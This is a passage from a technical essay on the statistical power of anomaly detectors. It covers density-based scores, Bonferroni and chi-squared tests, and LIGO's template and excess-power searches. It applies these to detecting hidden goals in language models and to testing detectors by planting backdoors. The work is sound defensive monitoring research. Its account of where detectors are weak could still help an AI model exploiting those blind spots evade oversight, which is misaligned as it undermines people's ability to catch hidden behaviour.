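
Janssen's theorem assumes that the tester knows the distribution of normal data exactly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine a different problem that arises even with that knowledge. Many detectors follow Fisher's logic and raise an alarm where the probability density of normal data is low. But with continuous data, the density at a point depends on the chosen units and coordinates.

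Suppose the gaps between a user's requests to a server follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute. The density of the gaps in minutes is highest at zero and falls steadily, so a detector with α = 1% raises an alarm on gaps longer than 4.6 minutes. If an engineer records the logarithm of the gaps instead, the new density is the old one multiplied by the length of the gap, so very short gaps also have a low density. With the same α, the detector now raises an alarm on gaps shorter than about half a second or longer than about 6.6 minutes.

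Both engineers have a perfect model of the same data, and their detectors have the same false-alarm rate. If an automated attack sends ten requests a second, the first detector has no power against it, while the second flags every gap between requests. Only the first detector flags a five-minute pause.

A change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches space there. Le Lan and Dinh use this rule to prove that some change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere, which leaves a density-based detector unable to rank the points. They also prove that altering a single coordinate can produce almost any ranking, including the reverse of the original. In two or more dimensions, there is always a transformation that swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged.

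They also built an example from ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all of the pixels in an image were shades of black, with scattered white ones that most viewers would pick out as anomalies. White pixels were about a thousand times rarer than black ones, but the black ones occupied a volume of colour values a thousand times as large, so the two had equal density. The true density was lowest for a particular dark grey, so a detector based on it would flag pixels of that grey and pass the white ones.

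The worst of these transformations are constructed deliberately, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely tamper with data to defeat a detector. They worry that ordinary choices, such as how a camera processes an image, have similar effects without anybody noticing. Rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but taking logarithms does. The mathematics does not apply directly to discrete data such as text, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that a similar arbitrariness arises from how engineers divide text into tokens, the units that a language model processes.

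A likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore favour scores that compare the density of normal data with that of an explicit background distribution. Choosing the background means guessing how anomalies are distributed. A detector that uses normal density alone also depends on a guess, which is that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates its builders used. In the server example, one engineer has in effect assumed an even spread over minutes, and the other an even spread over the logarithm of minutes.

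### Do richer features hide simple anomalies?

People who build a detector without knowing where a danger will appear have a reason to measure as much as possible. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that adding measurements eventually makes detection worse. In their analogy, an explorer ranks stones by how unusual they are. The more properties the explorer considers, the less a stone's extraordinary hardness affects its rank.

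In a toy model by Reiss and colleagues, normal data has d independent attributes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly shifts one of them by Δ. The detector raises an alarm where the density of normal data is low, which here means where the Mahalanobis distance is large. The random variation that the irrelevant attributes add to the squared distance grows in proportion to √d, while the anomaly still adds only Δ² on average. They show that for large d, the gap between power and the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With 10,000 attributes, a shift of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, power is only about 1.2%.

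The mathematics is sound for this detector, but it assumes that the anomaly stays the same size as the number of attributes grows. A more capable network might represent the danger more distinctly and so increase Δ. To offset the added attributes, Δ has to grow as the fourth root of d, so sixteen times as many attributes require twice the shift. Aslan and Zech report that the sensitivity of a binned test to gradual departures also falls roughly as the fourth root of the number of bins. In Rolke's simulations, too, a coarser grid gave higher power in almost all cases.

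Reiss and colleagues tested the idea on medical records with eight attributes, treating healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies. They added attributes in order of relevance. Detection improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with each one after that. This directly supports the toy model, though on a very small scale. The researchers could rank the attributes only because they knew which illness they were looking for.

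Their larger experiments used images. They took features from networks such as DINO, which others had already trained on a large image collection, and scored each new image by its distance to the nearest normal ones. They then trained a probe on the same features using labelled anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for DINO, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is chance).

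| What was unusual about the image | Distance to normal images | Probe trained on labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of a face | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facial expression | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Hair colour | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Beard style | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The features evidently contained a good deal of information about beards, but the detector could hardly use it. Reiss and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to irrelevant attributes, but the probe also had labelled examples of the anomaly, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. Detection also did not get worse as the networks improved, since the pretrained networks generally did better than one trained from scratch on the normal images alone. So the image experiments show that strong features can leave simple anomalies almost undetected, while the claim that ever richer features make detection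 worse rests on the toy model and the medical records. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet extended the theory to more realistic distributions and that they studied only density-based detectors.

### Betting on a few directions

Hypothesis-free detectors can still be useful. Janssen's limit is severe when a danger could lie in any of thousands of directions, but real dangers may lie in only a few. Janssen suggests that statisticians decide which directions matter most and concentrate their power there. Choosing what to measure is one way to favor some directions without fully describing the danger.

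Suppose the builders watch ten of 10,000 activations and give each a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, for a total of about 1%. The detector's power is about 47% if the danger raises one of those ten by 3 standard deviations, but 1% if it raises any other activation. No test that treats all 10,000 directions alike can have power above 10% at the same total false-alarm rate, so watching only ten is worthwhile if the builders have at least a one-in-five chance of having chosen the right ones. They cannot estimate that chance from normal data, because it depends on the danger.

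Reiss and colleagues measured how a detector's performance depends on what its features were trained to distinguish. When the anomaly was an unfamiliar car model, features from a general image network gave an AUROC of 0.88. Training the network further to tell car models apart, using only normal images, raised the AUROC to 0.97, while training it to tell viewing angles apart lowered it to 0.67. For an unfamiliar face, the AUROC was 0.98 with general features, nearly 1.00 after training on identity, and 0.73 after training on the angle of the head. For an unfamiliar facial expression, the right training raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71. The wrong training left it at 0.55, since the general features were already little better than chance.

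## How much power is lost by not knowing what to look for?

Suppose that a detector receives d measurements. On normal data, they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The danger raises only one of them by 5. Three builders each make a detector with a false-alarm rate of α = 0.1%. The first knows which measurement the danger will raise, the second knows only that it will raise one of the d, and the third does not know what form the danger will take. In this simple case, we can calculate the power of all three detectors.

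A language model's activations are neither independent nor exactly normal, but engineers can transform them so that they are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the squares of the transformed activations. The third builder's detector uses this sum, so it is an idealised version of Johnston and colleagues' detector.

### Three thresholds

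The builder who knows the direction watches one measurement and ignores the rest. The builder sets the threshold at 3.09, which a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability of 0.1%. The danger moves the average of that measurement to 5, which is 1.91 standard deviations above the threshold, so the power is 97%. The power stays at 97% however many other measurements there are.

The second builder runs d tests, one for each measurement, and raises an alarm if any of them passes its threshold. The builder applies the Bonferroni correction, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of α/d. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below α. With 1,000 measurements, each test has a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a threshold of 4.75. The danger's average of 5 is 0.25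 above that threshold, which gives a power of 60%.

The third builder adds up the squares of all the measurements and raises an alarm if the total is too high. On normal data, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. For α = 0.1%, the threshold is 29.6 with 10 measurements, 149.4 with 100, and 1,143.9 with 1,000.

When the danger is present, the total follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which has a higher mean than the ordinary one. For example, the square of a standard normal variable Z has a mean of 1, but (Z + 5)² has a mean of 26. For a shift of size K, the total has a mean of d + K² and a variance of 2d + 4K². Only the size of the shift matters, because the axes can always be rotated to put the whole shift on one axis without changing the sum of squares or the distribution of the noise. The power is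 the probability that an ordinary chi-squared variable with d + 2N degrees of freedom passes the threshold, averaged over N, where N follows a Poisson distribution with mean K²/2.

With 1,000 measurements, the danger raises the average total from 1,000 to 1,025, but the threshold is 1,144. Chance alone moves the total by about 45 in either direction, so an increase of 25 is hard to detect.

| Number of measurements (d) | Power, known direction | Power, bank of d tests | Power, omnibus test |
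|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 90% | 66.5% |
| 100 | 97% | 77% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 60% | 0.6% |

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the test's power divided by α. This ratio is about 970 for the known-direction test. As d increases, it falls from about 900 to 770 to 600 for the bank, and from about 665 to 85 to 6 for the omnibus test. If the prior odds of danger are 1 to 999, an alarm from the known-direction test raises the probability of danger to about 49%. With 1,000 measurements, an alarm from the bank raises it to about 38%, and an alarm from the omnibus test raises it to 0.6%.

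The absence of an alarm is also less informative when we don't know what to look for. With 1,000 measurements, no alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.03 for the known-direction test, 0.4 for the bank and 0.995 for the omnibus test.

### How the cost grows with the number of measurements

The bank loses power slowly as d grows because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²/2), apart from a factor that changes slowly. Setting this equal to α/d gives a threshold of about √(2 ln d + 2 ln(1/α)). For very large d the first term dominates, so the smallest shift the bank can detect grows roughly as √(2 ln d).

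To reach a given power, the omnibus test needs a shift that grows as the fourth root of d, as in the toy model by Reiss and colleagues. The next table gives the shift at which each detector reaches 50% power. When the direction is known, that shift is 3.09 for every d.

| Number of measurements (d) | Shift needed, bank | Shift needed, omnibus test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
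| 1,000 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 66 |

If the danger shifts every observation slightly, an overseer can recover the lost power by averaging more observations. To reach 50% power with 1,000 measurements, the bank needs about 2.4 times as many observations as a test of the known direction, and the omnibus test needs about 15 times as many. With a million measurements, the bank needs about 4 times as many and the omnibus test about 460 times as many.

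A cleverer omnibus test cannot avoid the fourth root. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, studied the tests with the best possible power in their worst direction, and showed that the signal they need also grows as the fourth root of the number of dimensions. The bank does better because its builder has ruled out nearly every direction. A space of 1,000 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and the bank covers the 1,000 in which a single measurement changes. (Janssen's inequality for a list of separate directions places no limit on power at a shift of 5 with so short a list.)

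### A rough guess at the direction

Builders will rarely know the direction exactly. If a builder tests a direction at an angle θ to the true one, the shift along that direction is 5 cos θ instead of 5, while the threshold is still 3.09. At 45° the power is 67%, about the same as for the omnibus test with 10 measurements. At 60° it is 28%, more than three times the power of the omnibus test with 100 measurements.

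With 1,000 measurements, the guessed direction could be about 83° off and still match the omnibus test's power of 0.6%. But even a guess that close requires some real knowledge of the danger, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. A guess at a right angle to the truth has a power of 0.1%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

### When the danger affects many measurements

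The bank's builder assumed that the danger would raise a single measurement. If it instead shifts all of them slightly, half upwards and half downwards, and the total size of the shift is still 5, each measurement moves by 5/√d. None of the tests in the bank matches this pattern. The omnibus test has the same power as before, because its power depends only on the total size of the shift.

| Number of measurements (d) | Change in each | Power, bank | Power, omnibus test |
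|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 7.9% | 66.5% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.42% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.13% | 0.59% |

With 1,000 measurements, the likelihood ratio of an alarm from the bank falls to about 1.3 (about 2.2 if all the measurements moved upwards), below the omnibus test's 6. Both detectors are nearly useless here, but when the danger is stronger, with a total shift of 12, the omnibus test has a power of 50% and the bank 0.3%. A builder who knew the pattern in advance could add up the measurements with the right signs and get a power of 97% at a shift of 5, as in the original problem.

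The bank's advantage disappears quickly as the danger affects more measurements. With 1,000 measurements and a total shift of 5, the bank's power is 60% if the danger raises one measurement and about 5% if it raises four equally. If the danger raises about 13, the bank is no better than the omnibus test.

Statisticians have worked out how the smallest detectable signal depends on this spread. If the danger affects at most s of d independent measurements, the squared shift that the best test needs is, up to a constant factor,

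s ln(1 + d/s²) when s is at most √d, and √d when s is larger.

The formula comes from *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation* (2021), which also covers correlated measurements. When s is 1, the squared shift grows as the logarithm of d, the bank's rate. Once s passes √d, or about 32 out of 1,000, it grows as √d, the omnibus test's rate. Beyond that point, a builder who doesn't know which measurements the danger affects can improve on the sum of squares by at most a constant factor. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) finds the same division for counts. A chi-squared test reaches the detection limit when many counts change, and a test of the largest count reaches it when very few do.

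Neither detector is good in between. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, studied the corresponding problem in regression, where an outcome may depend on a few of many candidate variables. Their results concern very large numbers of variables, but as a rough illustration with 10,000, a test based on sums of squares is close to optimal when more than about 100 variables matter, and a bank of separate tests is optimal when fewer than about 10 do. Between 10 and 100, both fall short of the best possible test and sometimes have no power.

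*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* recommends a method called higher criticism for this range. The method uses the number of small p-values as well as the size of the smallest. If 1,000 tests have nothing to find, about 10 should have p-values below 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 25 do, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, even if no single p-value is remarkable. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cutoffs and takes the largest excess. According to the paper, when the number of tests is very large, the method succeeds wherever a likelihood-ratio test would, without anyone having to specify how many measurements the danger affects or how strongly.

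It does less well with the numbers of tests common in practice. *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* compares several methods while holding the total shift fixed and varying how many tests share it, with all shifts upwards and α at 5%. The test it proposes adds up the logarithms of the p-values, from the smallest p-value up. It measures how unusual the sum is after each term and uses the most unusual result as its score. Simulations with no signal set the threshold, so the search over the number of terms does not raise the false-alarm rate.

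The table gives each method's lowest power across all the numbers of affected tests in the simulations, for a total shift of 3. A method designed with knowledge of which tests were affected would have a power of 91%.

| Method | 10 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted sums of logarithms | 63% | 23% |
| Higher criticism | 53% | 14% |
| Fisher's combination test | 49% | 15% |
| Bonferroni | 41% | 11% |

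Adapting to the number of affected tests helps, and with 1,000 tests it doubles the bank's worst-case power. Most of the power loss remains because it is still unknown which tests are affected. The method also has an advantage over the sum of squares in the earlier examples because it uses one-sided p-values, which require assuming that the danger only raises measurements.

### Excess power and matched filtering

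Astronomers who search for gravitational waves use both kinds of detector on the same data. Observatories such as LIGO detect these ripples in spacetime by using lasers to measure tiny changes in the lengths of two long arms. When physicists can calculate the waveform a source will produce, they test for that known direction with matched filtering, which compares the data with a template of the waveform. They don't know the masses and spins of the objects in advance, so they use a bank of templates that covers a range of values.

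*An excess power statistic for detection of burst sources of gravitational radiation* (Anderson, Brady and colleagues, 2000) analysed a method for detecting sources whose waveforms nobody could calculate, such as supernovae and, at that time, the final merger of two black holes. The method selects a stretch of time and a band of frequencies, adds up the power in that window relative to the usual noise, and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. The window's time-frequency volume, V, is its duration in seconds times its bandwidth in hertz. If the noise is Gaussian, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2V degrees of freedom, and a signal makes the distribution non-central. The excess power method is therefore the omnibus test with d = 2V.

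Anderson and colleagues show that this is the optimal method for someone who knows only the signal's duration and frequency band. Their Bayesian derivation assumes that all directions within that window are equally likely. Even this search has an implicit alternative, and it excludes every signal outside the window.

The amplitude of a gravitational wave falls in proportion to distance, so a method that needs twice the amplitude can detect sources only half as far away. Anderson and colleagues found that excess power reaches at least half the distance of matched filtering when V is no more than about 100. Halving the distance reduces the volume of space covered to an eighth, and the number of detectable events by roughly the same factor. Excess power is not competitive for neutron stars spiralling towards each other, because their signal lasts a long time and sweeps through many frequencies,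 which gives it a V above about 10,000.

The formulas for the idealised problem give similar figures. With a false-alarm rate of one in a billion and a power of 99%, matched filtering with a single known template needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8.4. Excess power needs about 15 when V is 100 and about 42 when V is 10,000, so it reaches 56% as far as matched filtering in the first case and 20% as far in the second. At 20% of the distance, it would detect fewer than one in a hundred of the events that matched filtering finds.

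Matched filtering's advantage also shrinks as the template bank grows. With 250,000 statistically independent templates, it needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10.2 instead of 8.4, so the excess power search with a V of 100 reaches about two-thirds as far. Anderson and colleagues describe excess power as the limiting case of matched filtering, with enough templates to fill the whole space of possible signals in the window. By their formula, an excess power search with a V of 100 and a false-alarm rate of one in a billion is as sensitive as matched filtering with about 4 × 10²³ templates.

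These comparisons assume Gaussian noise. Real instruments also produce glitches, short bursts of noise that can resemble the signal from a black hole merger. Anderson and colleagues warned that an excess power search cannot tell the two apart with a single detector and would need several.

### GW150914

On 14 September 2015, LIGO's two observatories made the first direct detection of a gravitational wave, GW150914, which came from the merger of two black holes. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first alert came three minutes after the signal, from a generic search, which looks for excess power that appears in both observatories with a similar waveform. A second generic search found the event independently within a few hours, and the matched-filter searches found it afterwards.

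The physicists could not switch off gravitational waves to record pure noise, so they made reference data by shifting the times of one observatory's data relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both observatories within a hundredth of a second, so any coincidence found after a shift of at least a second must be accidental. They repeated this with more than a million different shifts, turning 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years of background for the generic search. The matched-filter search, which used about 250,000 templates, had the equivalent of 608,000 years of background.

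Both searches sorted events into classes and compared each event with the background of its own class. To allow for having looked in several classes, they multiplied the false-alarm rate by the number of classes. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, gives these results:

| Search | Years of background | Louder background events in the class | Number of classes | False-alarm rate |
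|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, with a class for rising frequency | 67,400 | 0 | 3 | Below 1 in 22,500 years |
| Generic, without that class | 67,400 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 8,400 years |
| About 250,000 templates | 608,000 | 0 | 3 | Below 1 in 203,000 years |

In the first and last rows, no background event was as loud as GW150914, so the data could set only an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. Each bound is one event in a period equal to the length of the background divided by the number of classes. The template search has a bound nine times lower because it had nine times as much background, so the difference does not show that templates made the evidence nine times stronger. Of the three figures, only 1 in 8,400 years comes from counting background events.

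The two generic results are more instructive because they use the same data and events. The frequency of the wave rises as two black holes spiral together, so a class for events with rising frequency adds a rough description of the expected signal to a search that otherwise makes few assumptions. The four louder background events were all chance combinations of short glitches, and none fell into this class. Adding the class changed the result from a measured rate of 1 in 8,400 years to an upper bound of 1 in 22,500 years. Similarly, in the idealised problem, even a rough guess at the direction recovers a good deal of power.

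A template also helps reject glitches, which the idealised problem leaves out. The matched-filter search divides the data into several frequency bands and checks whether the power in each agrees with the template. If the mismatch is three times what noise would produce, the search divides the signal-to-noise ratio by about 1.55, so a glitch with a ratio of 12 would drop to 7.7.

GW150914 was too loud to show which search has more power. Its combined signal-to-noise ratio was 24, and the collaboration expected both searches to detect strong signals from black hole mergers. A weaker candidate from the same 16 days is more informative. It ranked second in the matched-filter search, with a false-alarm rate of one per 2.3 years and a 2% probability that noise would produce something as significant during the observations. In the main generic search, every event except GW150914 was consistent with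 noise. This is only one candidate, and a 2% probability is far too high to claim a discovery, but the result fits the expectation that templates matter most for faint signals.

More than a decade later, astronomers still run searches both with and without templates. Panther, Moncrieff and Button (2026) count more than 200 detected events in their review of the field, *Weak in the Presence of Beauty*, and note that efficient searches for merging black holes and neutron stars now need millions of templates. By the Gaussian calculation, going from 250,000 independent templates to 2.5 million raises the required signal-to-noise ratio by only about 3%. Searches without templates are generally less sensitive, but they can detect signals that the template banks represent poorly, such as those from mergers of black holes on elongated orbits or the collapse of a massive star's core. Adding templates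 only slightly reduces power against signals already in the bank, so the case for a search without them depends largely on coverage, the probability that the bank contains the real signal.

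## How can power be estimated without an example of the real danger?

In the idealised problem, formulas gave the power because the danger was a known shift in a known kind of noise. Nobody has such a formula for a hidden goal in a language model. Builders can instead plant an anomaly, a known departure inserted on purpose, and see whether the detector raises an alarm. They can report the number of detections, the weakest planted anomaly the detector reliably finds, its success on kinds of anomaly its designers never saw, its average power over a stated prior, or its worst-case power. Each figure holds for some population of dangers, and the hard part is arguing that the real danger belongs to that population.

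### Counting detections

The simplest method is to plant n anomalies, run the detector at its usual threshold and count how many it catches. Suppose the anomalies are drawn independently from some population of dangers, and let π be the detector's average power over that population. The detector then catches all n with probability πⁿ. If it does catch them all, setting πⁿ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on π of 0.05^(1/n). If it misses some, the bound is the value of π at which the probability of catching at least as many as it did is 5%.

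| Planted | Detected | Lower bound on average power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 93 | 92 | 95% |

A claim of 95% power therefore requires 59 detections out of 59, or 92 out of 93. The bound applies to average power across the population, so ten detections out of ten are still compatible with a detector that always catches 74% of the population and never catches the rest.

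Planted backdoors have to be independent in kind, because a thousand that differ only in their trigger word provide little more information than one. If a builder plants 100 variants from each of ten families, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results provide about as much information as 20 independent backdoors. One backdoor from each of 59 families would provide more.

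*The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) describes thousands of hardware injections, in which LIGO's physicists moved the instrument's mirrors at scheduled, catalogued times to imitate a passing gravitational wave. They also add simulated signals to recorded data in software, which is easier but tests only the analysis. Training a behaviour into a language model resembles a hardware injection. Adding a shift to recorded activations resembles a software injection, and it assumes that the builder knows how the danger would appear in the activations.

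Builders also need to check that a planted signal is actually in the data, because otherwise a failure to plant it looks the same as a failure to detect it. Tau and Whelan (2025), in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, searched for two planted signals that each imitated a spinning neutron star. They confirmed that the second was present by running a deeper search at its true parameters, a search that would have been computationally infeasible over the full parameter range.

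Planted test signals need to be recorded carefully so that they aren't mistaken for real ones. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026, *GW070605*) reanalysed LIGO data from 2005 to 2010 and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars. They estimated that noise would produce an event this significant less than once in a billion years. The event was a hardware injection, a simulated signal deliberately added to the detector, from June 2007 that was missing from the official list.

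### The weakest plant that the detector finds

A detector may catch many planted anomalies only because the builder made them too obvious. The builder can instead plant the same kind of anomaly at several strengths, draw a power curve, and report the strength at which power reaches 90%. In the idealised problem with 1,000 measurements and an α of 0.1%, that strength is a shift of 4.4 for the test of a known direction, 6.0 for the bank and about 15 for the omnibus test.

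This method assumes that the builder can change an anomaly's strength without changing its kind. With a language model, the strength might be the share of training examples that teach the hidden behaviour. Showing with 95% confidence that power is at least 90% at one strength requires detecting 29 out of 29 planted anomalies, or 45 out of 46, so a full curve of power against strength may require hundreds. Fitting a smooth curve to all the results reduces that number, but requires assuming the curve's shape.

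Each kind of anomaly needs its own power curve. Abreu de Souza, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on simulated particle collisions that contained only known physics, then tested them on samples with planted signals. They measured signal strength as S/√B, the number of planted events divided by the square root of the number of background events. That square root is roughly the size of a chance fluctuation in the background. For a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into two Z bosons, one detector gave p-values below 0.05 once S/√B reached about 4. The same detector did not detect a heavy Higgs boson produced together with top quarks, even at 5.

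The curve also applies to only one threshold. Fong and colleagues compared a modern search of the LIGO data with the original one and found the two equally sensitive at the threshold used for null results. But at a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years, the modern search would detect about 55 times as many events.

### Tuning a detector on planted anomalies

Builders often use the same planted examples to improve the detector and to measure its power. In *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), physicists used simulated signals to measure the search's sensitivity and to help tune its selection rules.

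Using the same planted examples to choose a detector's settings and to estimate its power can make the estimate too high. Suppose a builder tries 20 settings, each with a true power of 50%, on the same ten examples. If the results are independent, at least one setting will catch eight or more of the ten about two-thirds of the time. About 19% of the time, at least one will catch nine or more, which would seem to support a power of at least 61%.

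Tuning a detector on planted cases also shifts it toward a specific alternative. Every score is the most powerful test for some alternative, so a builder who picks the score that catches the most planted cases is picking the one whose implicit alternative best resembles them. With enough planted cases and enough scores to choose from, the builder would end up with the likelihood ratio between planted and normal cases, which is the Neyman–Pearson test for the planted population. A probe trained on the planted cases approximates this test. Light tuning only partly gives the detector a specified alternative, but it already makes the detector's power on the planted cases a worse guide to its power on anything else.

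Tuning on normal data alone would avoid this problem, but some choices cannot be made that way. Abreu de Souza and colleagues call these untunable hyperparameters. One of their detectors is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the 32 features of an event into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the event. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Normal data can help in choosing the number of layers, because some networks reconstruct normal events better than others, but not in choosing how many numbers to compress the event into. Reconstruction kept improving as that number rose, but better reconstruction did not lead to better detection of the planted signals.

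Abreu de Souza and colleagues tried compressed sizes from 1 to 31, training ten models for each. The AUROC hardly changed, but when they tested whole samples with an S/√B of 2, the p-values varied considerably between sizes, with no trend that identified a best size. The choice of test statistic mattered even more. A statistic that takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does, never brought the median p-value below 0.05 for any detector or any of the six signals. Another, which sums the squared gaps over all scores, did so for most signals when used with the two neural-network detectors. These detectors give a few events extremely high scores, which the second statistic takes into account.

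AUROC was also misleading for ranking detectors. Two simpler detectors had a higher AUROC than one of the neural networks but gave weaker evidence against the null hypothesis. All these comparisons used planted signals, so a builder with only normal data could not have made them. Abreu de Souza and colleagues suggest combining detectors with different settings, which avoids relying on one setting but requires a correction for testing the same data more than once.

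### Holding out whole families

Builders can imitate an unforeseen danger by setting aside whole families of anomalies while they design the detector. They use the remaining families to choose the layers, features and settings, fix the design, and then test the detector once on the families they set aside. Setting aside individual anomalies is not enough, because a detector tuned on 50 backdoors will probably do well on another one. The test estimates the detector's power against a new family from the same source. Applying that estimate to the real danger assumes that the danger differs from the known families about as much as they differ from one another.

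A builder with only ten families can design the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until each family has been the test family. This works for settings that a program chooses, because the program can start afresh each time. It doesn't work for choices made by a human designer who has studied all ten families, because what the designer learned from the test family can influence those choices.

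The LHC Olympics was a contest to find anomalies hidden in simulated particle collisions, and Hein and colleagues later used its data. According to *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), the organisers released practice data along with several "black boxes". Black Box 1 contained 834 planted events per million, and Black Box 3 contained a heavy particle that could decay in two different ways. Black Box 2 contained no anomaly, but the organisers produced it with different simulation software. A method that raised an alarm on it might have been reacting only to the change of software, a form of benign novelty.

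*The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) lists choosing the black boxes among the biggest difficulties. The anomalies had to be easy enough to make the contest feasible, but too hard for existing methods. The share of anomalies found therefore depends on how hard the organisers made them, and cannot serve as an estimate of power against whatever anomalies exist in nature.

Amram and colleagues recommend that future searches use hidden signals in the same way, citing the LHC Olympics and the Dark Machines challenge, two community contests in anomaly detection. An outside party would choose signals within the scope of the search, and the physicists would test their method on these signals only after finalising it. Amram and colleagues concede that this secrecy may be hard to arrange within an experimental collaboration. *ML-based Model Agnostic Searches in Particle Physics* (Amram, 2026) also warns against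 over-optimising the choice of features on benchmarks.

### An average or a worst case

To combine the results for several kinds of danger, builders can average them over a stated prior. The prior gives each kind a weight equal to its probability, assuming that some danger is present. If kind j has weight wⱼ and the detector's power against it is πⱼ, the average power is

π = Σ wⱼπⱼ

The likelihood ratio of an alarm should use this power, because it is the overall probability of an alarm when one of the listed dangers is present. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's 2007 slides, *Blind Injection*, describe a prior of this kind. For each planted signal, a random process would choose the distance, sky position, mass and spin within set bounds.

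The prior can decide which detector looks better. With ten measurements, a total shift of 5 and an α of 0.1%, the bank's power is 90% if the danger raises a single measurement, but 7.9% if it shifts all ten by the same amount, half of them up and half down. The omnibus test has a power of 66.5% in both cases. With equal weights on the two cases, the bank's power averages 49%. The bank has the higher average only if the first kind of danger has a probability above about 71%.

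A builder who does not trust any prior can report the lowest power over a stated class of dangers. In this example, that is 7.9% for the bank and 66.5% for the omnibus test. The class needs a minimum strength, since otherwise it includes dangers too weak for any detector to find. It also has to be narrow enough to avoid Janssen's limit, which would keep the lowest power close to the false-alarm rate.

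Experiments alone can rarely guarantee a detector's minimum power against a whole class of dangers. The lowest power measured in tests is only an upper limit on that minimum, because an untested danger may be harder to detect. A guarantee requires a mathematical argument, such as the one showing that the omnibus test is equally sensitive in every direction.

Measurement noise also affects the minimum, but tends to lower it. Suppose the true power is 80% for each of ten families, and the builder tests 20 plants from each. The lowest observed detection rate will be 65% or less about 60% of the time. The builder should therefore test the apparently weakest family again with new plants before reporting its detection rate.

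A single estimate of power can obscure large differences between kinds of signal. Amram and colleagues describe tests with about 20 kinds of planted signal for a search by CMS, one of the large experiments at the LHC. Selecting events by their anomaly score made some signals up to six times as significant as in the same search without the selection. For several harder signals, none of the detectors improved the significance.

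The improvement factor is roughly the share of signal events selected divided by the square root of the share of background events selected. A detector that keeps half of the signal and a quarter of the background gains nothing, since 0.5/√0.25 is 1. The physicists also trained a supervised classifier on each signal to see how much better a detector could do with examples of that signal. The anomaly detectors were generally worse by a factor of two or more.

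### When power depends on how much signal is present

If a search finds nothing, physicists usually publish an exclusion limit, which is the signal strength above which the result rules a signal out. Finding this limit is fairly simple if the detector was fixed before the search. Suppose the detector selects 30% of signal events, and physicists would almost certainly notice more than 30 selected signal events. If they notice nothing, they can rule out a signal of more than 100 events.

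In a weakly supervised search, the detector varies with the data, because physicists train a classifier to distinguish data that may contain a signal from data they assume contains none. If there is no signal, the classifier can learn only chance differences, so it would be poor at selecting a real signal. As the amount of signal grows, the classifier becomes nearly as good as a supervised one. Amram and colleagues point out that this dependence on the amount of signal makes it harder to turn a null result into an exclusion limit.

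Suppose physicists need 30 selected events to notice a signal, and a classifier trained on data with no signal would select only 2% of signal events. Using that classifier to set the limit would rule out only signals of more than 1,500 events. This is too pessimistic, because a real signal would have changed the classifier's training. If the data had contained 300 signal events, the classifier might have learned to select 20% of them, or 60 events. That is twice as many as the physicists needed, so the null result rules out a signal of 300.

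To find the correct limit, physicists have to plant signals of different strengths in the data and retrain the classifier each time. Amram and colleagues note that a comprehensive scan of possible signals is currently impractical because this takes so much computation. The real data may also contain a weak, undetected signal, which could affect how well the classifier finds the planted one. The CMS physicists checked for this and found no significant effect on the reliability of their limits, but that may not hold for other searches.

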